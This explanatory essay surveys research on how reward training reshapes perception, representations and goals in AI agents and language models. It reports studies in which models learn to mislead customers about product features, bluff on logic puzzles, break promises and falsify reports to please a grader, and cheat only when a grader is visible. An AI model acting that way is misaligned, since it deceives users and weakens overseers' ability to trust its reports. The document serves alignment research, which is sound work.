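Exposure and reward shape an animal's brain together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but in large AI models they mostly act one after the other. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A vision-language model also has an image encoder, which usually learned from captioned pictures before engineers joined it to the language model. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for, say, solving a mathematics problem or reaching the goal in a game.

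When a large pretrained model is trained with reinforcement learning, usually nothing separates perception from policy. In a language model, the same network encodes the question and chooses the answer, so the gradient can change any of its weights. In DreamerV2, by contrast, the signal to maximise reward updated only the actor. Researchers can compare the language model before and after this training, and can also compare it with a copy that was instead trained to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

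Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the correct answers up with a strength of 0.75 and the wrong ones down with a strength of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

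### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers in similar proportions, rather than confined to the layers closest to the output.

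Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. With two training methods, 94% and 90.5% of the final weights matched those from the full training, and the restricted models scored slightly higher on tests.

How many weights change during training seems to depend more on the data than on the reward. A model that already tends to write an answer needs little adjustment to write it more often. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69% to 91% of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the models had written themselves. When models learned from preferences between answers unlike their own, only about 7% were unchanged.

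Later researchers dispute how to count changed weights. Most of these models store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which larger numbers are spaced further apart. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0001, this tolerance would miss a change of nearly 10%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scaled the tolerance to each weight's size and found more change.

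| What the researchers compared | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training, fixed tolerance (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Whole training, scaled tolerance (Zhu and colleagues) | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| One training step, exact match (Miahi and Belilovsky) | about 99% | not measured |

The last row comes from Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step, but that rounding hides nearly all the resulting changes. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its BF16 value changes, and a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps can add up, but it takes about 13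 steps in the same direction to change the model's calculations.

Most weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning because their updates are too small for the number format to register. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes an underlying update that can affect nearly every weight. Some of the difference from supervised fine-tuning may also come from the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky say is usually lower in reinforcement learning because larger steps make training unstable.

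Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding explains everything, because the visible changes occur in similar places across runs. In five models that started from the same weights but trained on different data, many of the same weights changed, more than chance would predict. These changes largely avoided each layer's principal directions, the patterns of activity it amplifies most. Supervised fine-tuning altered those directions more.

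### Why a small change can matter

Changing 5% of the weights in a model with 8 billion means changing 400 million, and changing even one can reverse a decision. Suppose a single weight connects "the ball is on the left" to "move left" in a Breakout network. Flipping its sign would send the paddle the wrong way while leaving the encoder unchanged. Small changes to many weights can also add up. If a unit has 10,000 active inputs of size 1 and each of their weights rises by 0.0001, the unit's total input rises by 1.

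*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) let reinforcement learning adjust only a tiny number of parameters. The updates often took up less than a kilobyte, yet the models often performed nearly as well as with full training. This worked only with large models and only with reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that the models could already do most of what the task required, and the reward only had to elicit that ability.

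Counting weights therefore can't settle whether reward has changed a model's representations. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's activity on the same inputs before and after training. The inputs have to match because activity also depends on how they are presented. In Halvagal and colleagues' maze test, a language model with fixed weights grouped the same positions differently in different text formats.

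*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a common set of features to describe the activity of two models and measures how specific each feature is to one of them. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features to the original model and suppressed many existing ones, whereas reinforcement learning added and suppressed few.

A second comparison tracked a direction in a model's activity that distinguishes answers based on a supplied text from answers based on what the model already knew. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that preference training raised the proportion of answers that used the text from 58% to 96%, but the direction hardly moved, with a cosine of at least 0.968 between its old and new versions. GRPO barely increased use of the text, so the result applies only to preference training.

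However, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found much larger changes after GRPO. For a direction that separates reasoning from memorised answers, the average cosine between the old and new versions was only 0.45. The cosine between the model's old and new activity was 0.99 in the first layer but 0.49 by layer 28. A direction can turn without the model losing any information. But the pattern across layers suggests that reward has the least effect on early processing, the part that matters most for perception.

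### Vision encoders after reinforcement learning

In a vision-language model, the encoder is a separate component, so researchers can remove it after training and test it alone. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, did this with models that they had first trained on about three million images with questions or descriptions. They then trained two copies of each model on the same 20,000 questions about images. For each question, they had a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce $y^+$. The other learned by DPO (direct preference optimisation), which lowers

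$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The error falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

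Song and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model is never rewarded for something it tried. This is an advantage for studying perception, because both copies learned from fixed data and the policy couldn't influence the encoder by choosing what it saw.

Song and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise the objects in photographs. For two of the encoders, accuracy was 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points higher after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. DPO's gradients were also strongest in the parts of the image that the question was about, while those from supervised fine-tuning were more scattered.

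They repeated the comparison with GRPO, which does learn from the model's own answers, on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. All the scores are percentages.

| Training | Recognising objects, encoder alone | Locating objects, encoder alone | Questions about text and charts | Questions that need knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 33.7 | 69.0 | 55.0 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 35.5 | 73.3 | 56.7 |

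These results give no sign of distortion, because an encoder that had learned to misreport images to please a grader would be unlikely to improve on ordinary photographs. They are weaker evidence that reward improves vision, because DPO received the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so supervised fine-tuning had less information, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing two kinds of training also can't show whether one improved the encoder or the other damaged it. But when Song and colleagues increased the examples from 3,000 to 40,000, recognition improved with DPO and not with supervised fine-tuning, so DPO probably did more than avoid damage.

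The effect was also small compared with that of the training both copies shared. Song and colleagues put several of the trained encoders into new models and tested how well those models answered questions. For one encoder, the new model averaged 52.4 with the original version, 54.6 with the supervised version and 55.6 with the DPO version, so about two thirds of the total gain didn't depend on the preferences.

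Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the encoder in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO in four environments. In one, FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, the model's success rate rose from 16% to 78%. They also asked the model simple questions about still images, such as how many holes there were. GRPO raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 percentage points across the environments, whereas supervised fine-tuning on expert play didn't improve it.

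To find out where the improvement came from, they trained probes on the model's activity at 11 points during training. A probe on the vision encoder identified the number of holes correctly between 66% and 69% of the time, with no upward trend over training. The accuracy of a probe halfway through the language model rose from 81% to 92%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the encoder probe's accuracy stayed between 21% and 24%, while the language model probe's accuracy rose from 48% to 64%.

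The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so a probe on the language model can outperform one on the encoder only if the encoder's output already contained the information. The encoder's probe must therefore have missed some of it. Reward seems to have made this information easier for the later layers to use. But as Zhang and colleagues note, a steady probe score doesn't prove that the encoder stayed the same.

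Part of the change was in attention. The language model's attention to the average piece of an image rose by about 5% during training, although the average piece of text still received over seven times as much. Zhang and colleagues imitated this shift in the untrained model by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image pieces in the later layers. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each image piece gets 1.65 times its previous weight before the network rescales the weights to add up to 1. With suitable constants, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on FrozenLake questions and by 1 to 3 points in the other environments. Increasing attention to text instead lowered the FrozenLake score to 23.3%. Some of the apparent improvement in vision therefore came from the model's greater tendency to use what the encoder already provided.

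The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues trained with GRPO for 1,500 steps, ten times as long as Zhang and colleagues, and tested on photographs instead of game screens. They also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, not with the starting model, so GRPO could have left the encoder mostly unchanged while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

Reward does not always help a model use an image. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), training with GRPO on plain images of spatial puzzles changed one model's accuracy from 1.4% to 0.8% and another's from 0.2% to 0.4%. When the images also contained written symbols, the same training raised accuracy from 1.4% to 5.2% and from 1.2% to 5.8%. GRPO can have nothing to learn from when a model rarely succeeds, but the first model started at 1.4% with both kinds of image. The plain images therefore also seem to have made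 it harder to turn occasional success into a general improvement.

### Insulating the backbone of a robot model

Robotics engineers have reason to protect a pretrained model from later training even when that training uses no reward. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by combining a pretrained vision-language model (the backbone) with a smaller network that produces the movements (the action expert). The expert starts with random weights, and according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), attaching it can damage what the backbone has learned about the meaning of words and images, and can slow training.

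*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, proposes a stopped gradient between the two. The expert learns to turn random numbers into a recorded robot movement, and it gets its information about the scene by attention to the backbone. At each layer, it compares its own queries $Q_a$ with the backbone's keys $K_b$ to decide where to attend, then takes in the corresponding values $V_b$. Insulation blocks the gradient at both points:

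$$P_{ab} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_a = P_{aa}V_a + P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)$$

Here $P_{ab}$ is the expert's attention to the backbone, $P_{aa}$ is its attention to its own activity $V_a$, $d$ is the length of a key, and $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the gradient. The backbone never attends to the expert, so the gradient has no other path into the backbone. *FineART* (2026) shows that the gradient of the expert's error is then exactly zero for every weight in the backbone.

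With the block in place, an expert cannot train the backbone to include a visual detail it has left out, such as the angle of a cup's handle. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that the experts in two current robot models have access to the camera images only through the backbone. Physical Intelligence therefore also trains the backbone itself to predict the robot's actions, as a sequence of symbols like the words it already produces. The company calls the block sensible only with this extra training.

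*LabVLA* (2026), a later model for laboratory robots, uses the same arrangement because, according to the paper, the expert's gradient makes the backbone worse at following instructions and at finding rare instruments in an image. This loss of general knowledge in favour of what the training movements require is a case of selection.

However, the blocked signal here comes from imitation. The expert's error measures how far its output is from a movement that a robot made, so representing the scene as better than it is wouldn't reduce the error. These models support the case for shielding a pretrained encoder from an untrained policy, but they provide no evidence about whether reward would cause that kind of distortion. They also don't completely separate perception from action, since the backbone still learns from the actions in another form.

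### What the model represents and what it says

Training on human approval is closer to the danger Byrnes described. A shop's AI assistant might get a higher rating for telling a customer that a cheap phone supports 5G when it doesn't. As with the models that graded their own summaries, we can't tell from a higher score whether the assistant has come to represent the phone as having 5G or still represents it as lacking 5G but says otherwise.

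*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model, Llama-3-8B, with a version trained to satisfy users, using both as assistants in 3,600 simulated shopping scenarios. The assistant had information that a product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it didn't, or no information either way. After the training, the proportion of answers saying that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the feature was missing, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information.

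To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each possible first word of the answer. They then compared this belief $p$ with the claim $y$ that the model made to the customer, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after the training, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

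The index can't fully support that conclusion, because it also rises when a model needs less confidence to say "true". If a model's beliefs $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its index is 0.13 if it says "true" whenever $p$ is above 0.5, and 0.48 if it does so whenever $p$ is above 0.1. A model with the lower threshold would be dishonest, but it wouldn't be indifferent to the truth, because its beliefs are the same and its claims still depend entirely on them.

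The measure of belief, the model's multiple-choice answers, is also model output. Training could have changed the model's sales talk without changing those answers, or changed both while leaving its internal activity intact. Liang and colleagues didn't examine that activity, so their evidence shows a gap between two kinds of answer, not necessarily between belief and claim.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a probe instead. They gave a 3-billion-parameter language model logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed. The model received a reward of $b$ for answering "it follows" without a valid proof, whether or not the answer was true. If the statement didn't follow, the model could get a larger reward, $r$, by saying so and correctly listing everything that did follow. It initially got this list right 77% of the time.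 With $b = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, an honest attempt therefore earned about 0.92 on average, less than bluffing, and honesty collapsed in ten of the models they trained.

Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activity whether a statement followed. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the ten collapsed models. Given a random pair of puzzles, one whose statement followed and one whose statement didn't, the probe scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of statements that didn't follow had risen, so the probe's original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of them as following.

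Suppose the probe scored false statements around −2 and true ones around 2 before training, with a cutoff at 0. If training moves those scores to 1 and 3, the old cutoff classifies every statement as true, but a cutoff at 2 still separates them perfectly. Reward had shifted the representation in this way without erasing the difference between true and false statements. In models that ended up honest, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered, the probe was still at least 91% accurate at its original cutoff.

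Whether the shift is distortion depends on what the probe was measuring. When Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe, the model's answers mostly matched the truth, so the probe may have picked up a mixture of "this follows" and "I am about to say that this follows". In that case, the shift could come from the planned answer and the remaining difference from an accurate representation of the puzzle. The shift would be distortion if it caused later layers to treat false statements as true. Researchers could test whether the shift causes the bluff by moving the activity back along the same direction and checking whether the model then answers honestly, but this would not show whether the shift represents what follows or what the model plans to say.

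Bottman and Oblomkov review other work that also finds more information inside models than in their answers. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model stop saying "I don't know" even though a probe can still detect which questions the model can't answer. Nabi (2026) found that GRPO can rotate the direction a probe uses while a retrained probe stays just as accurate, so a fixed probe may sometimes become less accurate even when the model hasn't lost the information.

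In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, though, a program computed the reward, and the truth about each puzzle remained useful because the model also earned reward for proving statements that did follow. The truth may be less useful to an assistant trained on approval if customers never discover that the phone lacks 5G. Liang and colleagues studied that kind of reward but did not examine the model's internal activity, so training on approval might also change what a model represents as true.

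## How does perception affect which goals an agent learns?

An agent can only pursue what it can represent. If its encoder discards information about coins, for example, the agent can't learn to seek them, however much reward they bring. An encoder that represents coins makes that goal possible, but it also represents other things that are present when the agent gets the reward, and the agent may learn to value any of those instead.

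### Where the value goes

In Byrnes's account, when something turns out better than an animal expected, its brain raises the value of whatever became active in its world model about half a second earlier, and perhaps, to a lesser extent, of anything else the animal was thinking about. Predictive learning supplies the concepts in the world model, and reward attaches value to them. The animal plans toward whatever it values at the time, while learning keeps revising those values to match the reward.

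Suppose a coin always lies at the end of a level, and reaching it brings a reward $r$ of 10. A simple critic adds up the values of the features it finds there and corrects each value by

$$\Delta v_i = \eta\, s_i \Bigl(r - \sum_j v_j\Bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s_i$ is the feature's salience, or how quickly the network learns about it. If the end of the level has a salience of 4 and the coin a salience of 1, their values settle at 8 and 2. The critic then predicts the reward perfectly, so learning stops. If someone moves the coin, an agent with these values will prefer the end of the level. If the encoder didn't represent the coin at all, the end would get the full 10.

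Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect agents to pursue reward itself. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens its routines for recognising litter, approaching it and putting it away. The training program uses the reward to adjust the robot's weights, but the robot doesn't need to represent the reward.

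Byrnes agrees that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, but he thinks it can. If an agent's world model includes a concept of its own reward signal, the agent may come to value that signal, much as some people become hedonists and others don't. Another argument that reward can become the goal is that an agent that understood its training could choose whichever actions it expected to earn reward. If it tried this, training would strengthen the habit, as it would any other that earned reward.

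*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this condition with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread by natural selection. In a simple case, suppose a fraction $p$ of an agent's answers show some trait, and an update multiplies the weight of those answers by $w_1$ and the weight of the others by $w_0$. The fraction then changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)}{p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_0}$$

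With $p = 0.1$, $w_1 = 1.2$ and $w_0 = 1$, the trait becomes 1.8 percentage points more common. Its frequency doesn't change if $p = 0$, however large $w_1$ is.

Training can change how common a trait is even when the trait isn't what earns the reward. In one of the paper's experiments, reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait was correlated with quality. The reward function stayed the same, but the change in the trait's frequency depended on how strong that correlation was and how common the trait was at the start.

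### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

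Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The simple critic may explain why a little variety can be enough. When the coin is not at the end of the level, the critic predicts 2 for the coin, which is worth 10, and 8 for the end, which is worth nothing. Correcting these errors moves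 the value to the coin, though this takes longer if such levels are rare.

Other tasks may need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors and critics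 need different information.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agents could perceive the coin. Their encoders may have discarded it, or may have represented it without the agents learning to value it. The agents did collect moved coins slightly more often than they would have if the coins had been invisible, but *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a similar advantage could come from skill at avoiding hazards. A probe trained to find the coin in the encoders' activity would help show whether they represented it.

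### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Later research has focused on predicting and preventing the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training may not correct a wrong goal if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible return may never correct the goal.

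Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels that maximise the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is highest on levels where the coin is not in its usual place, so it gets more practice on those levels. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return is within that margin of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In simple grid worlds, agents trained with regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly chosen levels, though they sometimes still failed.

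The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. Its basic form also assumes that the agent can tell all the levels apart, which depends on perception because an encoder may give two levels the same representation.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects which features it values. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

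The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even for objects they had never seen in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem.

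Brown and Young also built a mathematical model of how these preferences form. Its simplest version works like the critic above. The table uses assumed saliences of 4 for shape and 1 for colour, and training stops when the goal object's total value reaches 10.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

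In the last row, the agent still values red, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching a red object. It values crosses more than before. It has learned little about black because the cross already accounted for most of the reward. Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents.

Even when Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young used one network design and ran each agent's training only once, so different features may be salient in other networks.

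### Too few features or too many

Suppose we train an agent to collect coins, and its encoder learns only from reward. If the coin is always at the end of the level in the rewarded levels, the encoder can ignore the coin without losing any reward. The agent might then be unable to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, which is the one distinction its designer cares about.

The second agent's encoder learns by prediction from recordings in which coins appear in many places, so it is more likely to represent the coin. But it may also represent the wall, the distance covered and the score on the screen. The agent's policy then learns from the same rewarded levels as the first agent's, and those levels don't determine which of these features should have value. So the second agent could also end up running to the wall.

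The second agent might be easier to correct, though. Training it on a few levels with the coin elsewhere would only have to move value from one existing feature to another, whereas the first agent would also have to learn to represent the coin. *CoinRun* reports that an agent learned the correct goal using a method designed for this problem. The agent first trained with the coin at the end of the level, then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, this time without any reward information.

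In practice, the difference between predictive and reward-trained encoders is less clear-cut. Predictive learning can miss a small object, such as the ball in Video Pinball. Reward-trained encoders can also pick up signs of reward, such as the score display in some of the Atari games Stooke and colleagues used.

Large language models resemble the second agent, because predicting text gives them a wide range of concepts before they receive any reward. An experiment by Chloe Li's team shows how much this earlier learning can matter. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team taught two copies of a model the same preferences about cheese. The team had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first copy then became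 more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer affordable art and fashion.

The two copies had learned the same preferences but connected them to different concepts. This is good evidence that what a model already represents affects how it generalises. However, the team taught the preferences by example and hasn't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

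A broad concept can also help good behavior generalize. In 2026, OpenAI reported training a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning data designed to encourage good traits, such as concern for human welfare. The model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and cheating for reward. It is unclear from this result which concept the training strengthened, but habits tied to the training examples would probably not have generalized so widely.

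### Varied training and the grader

A language model may also have learned from its training text that developers use automated graders to score models' answers. Whatever the grader rewards is then another feature the model could come to value. Varied training can teach an agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, but it doesn't distinguish the intended goal from what the grader rewards if the two agree in every training environment.

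Varied training might favour a model that pursues the grader's approval. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment gains 2 units of strength each time it earns reward. A general strategy of working out what the grader will approve of gains only 1 unit and starts 500 units behind, but it works in every environment. After 1,000 rewards in a single environment, the habit has a strength of 2,000 and the strategy 500. If the same 1,000 rewards are spread evenly over five environments, each environment needs its own habit, which reaches a strength of only 400, while the strategy still reaches 500.

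*Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a more detailed toy model, that enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it is less likely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

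In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend normally lead to the same behavior, so the researchers had to make the two conflict.

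They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

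| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version also sided with the grader more often on trivial questions of coding style. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training.

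The method also gave the right answer in cases where Højmark and colleagues already knew it. They trained three copies of another model, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the correct party each time. But the o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. They also don't test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction directly, because the later versions had simply received more training. A direct test would vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same.

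The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported repeating the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model favour its grader.

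Some evidence suggests that a model's representation of the grader can guide its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from those that were harder to exploit. The difference in the model's activity between these environments grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Reward may therefore have strengthened the model's perception of opportunities to exploit an environment as well as its tendency to act on them.

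An agent's tendency to misbehave can depend on whether a grader seems to be present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained in badly flawed environments. It cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on other tests. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only when the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

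Turner says this kind of cheating doesn't refute his argument, because a model that exploits a faulty test is usually finding an unintended solution, not pursuing reward for its own sake. The o3 results are harder to explain this way because the model's choices changed with its beliefs about the grader. But they don't show that the model valued reward as an end in itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training could equally favour a model that wants each of its actions reinforced, or one that wants its developers to deploy it. All these goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

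### When the representation changes

Even if an agent learns the right goal, it may later replace its model of the world with a better one that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He proposed translating the goal into the new model by finding a mapping between the old states and the new ones that preserves the effects of the agent's actions as closely as possible.

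Suppose an agent wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor, and its new model also records whether the lights are on. The agent can easily translate its goal into the new model by valuing the right-hand end whether the lights are on or off. But if it discovers that the corridor is a ring, there is no right-hand end, and no translation preserves everything it believed about moving left and right. An agent that values coins faces a different problem if it learns to tell real coins from chocolate ones. If the two had always behaved alike, its experience doesn't determine which it should now value.

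A neural network's goal could shift through a less dramatic change, in which further training turns the direction that represents an object. Suppose the critic values a coin at 10 because the coin produces activity in a particular direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* found that further training turned one direction in a language model so that its cosine with the old one was 0.45. If the coin's direction turned that far, the critic would value the coin at 4.5 unless the critic adapted too. Another feature whose activity moved towards the old direction would gain value. Reward would correct these errors only in situations that the agent still trained on.

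Freezing the encoder, as Dreamer 4 does with its tokenizer, prevents this kind of drift in the frozen part but also stops that part from learning new distinctions. Goals can persist through some further training without a freeze, though. Brown and Young's agents still valued features from their first goal after 3 million steps of training on a second, but Brown and Young didn't measure how much the representations had changed.

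## Is perception easier to interpret when it is trained apart from reward?

An agent that values the coin and an agent that values the wall behave alike until someone moves the coin. Researchers could tell them apart sooner if they could read what each agent represents. Reading these representations should be easier when perception is trained on prediction, for three reasons. Predictive features should match things in the world, because those things determine what the agent observes next. The features should stay the same when the agent gets a new objective. And people should be able to read them without first knowing the agent's goals.

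How interpretable a representation is depends on what we want to know about it. Recovering a ball's position with a probe doesn't show whether the agent uses that position to choose its actions, or whether a person could understand the rest of the representation. The agent may also rely on a feature that nobody can name.

### The case for readable world models

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that an agent's world model should be easier to read than its plans, habits or goals. One argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so different learners should arrive at much the same concepts. The other is that the planner and many separate habits all have to use the world model, so it needs to store its concepts in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out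 that format could read the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time. A habit, by contrast, needs only consistent inputs and outputs, so its inner workings could be disorganised.

Ruthenis concedes that current models don't seem to work this way. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it followed the edit in conversations about the tower, but didn't mention the tower in conversations about Rome. A model with a single store of facts would have been consistent. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have failed to find the unified world model, or that one forms only in more capable systems.

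Even a unified world model might depend on the agent's goals, because an agent needs to represent only what is relevant to its choices. Ruthenis gives the example of a driving system that ignores planes. Someone reading its world model would need to know the system's task to understand why planes were missing. One commenter similarly objected that there are many ways to divide up the same world, and that training affects which one a model learns.

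Pure prediction reduces this dependence, but the irrelevant detail that reconstruction can preserve would give an interpreter more to sort through.

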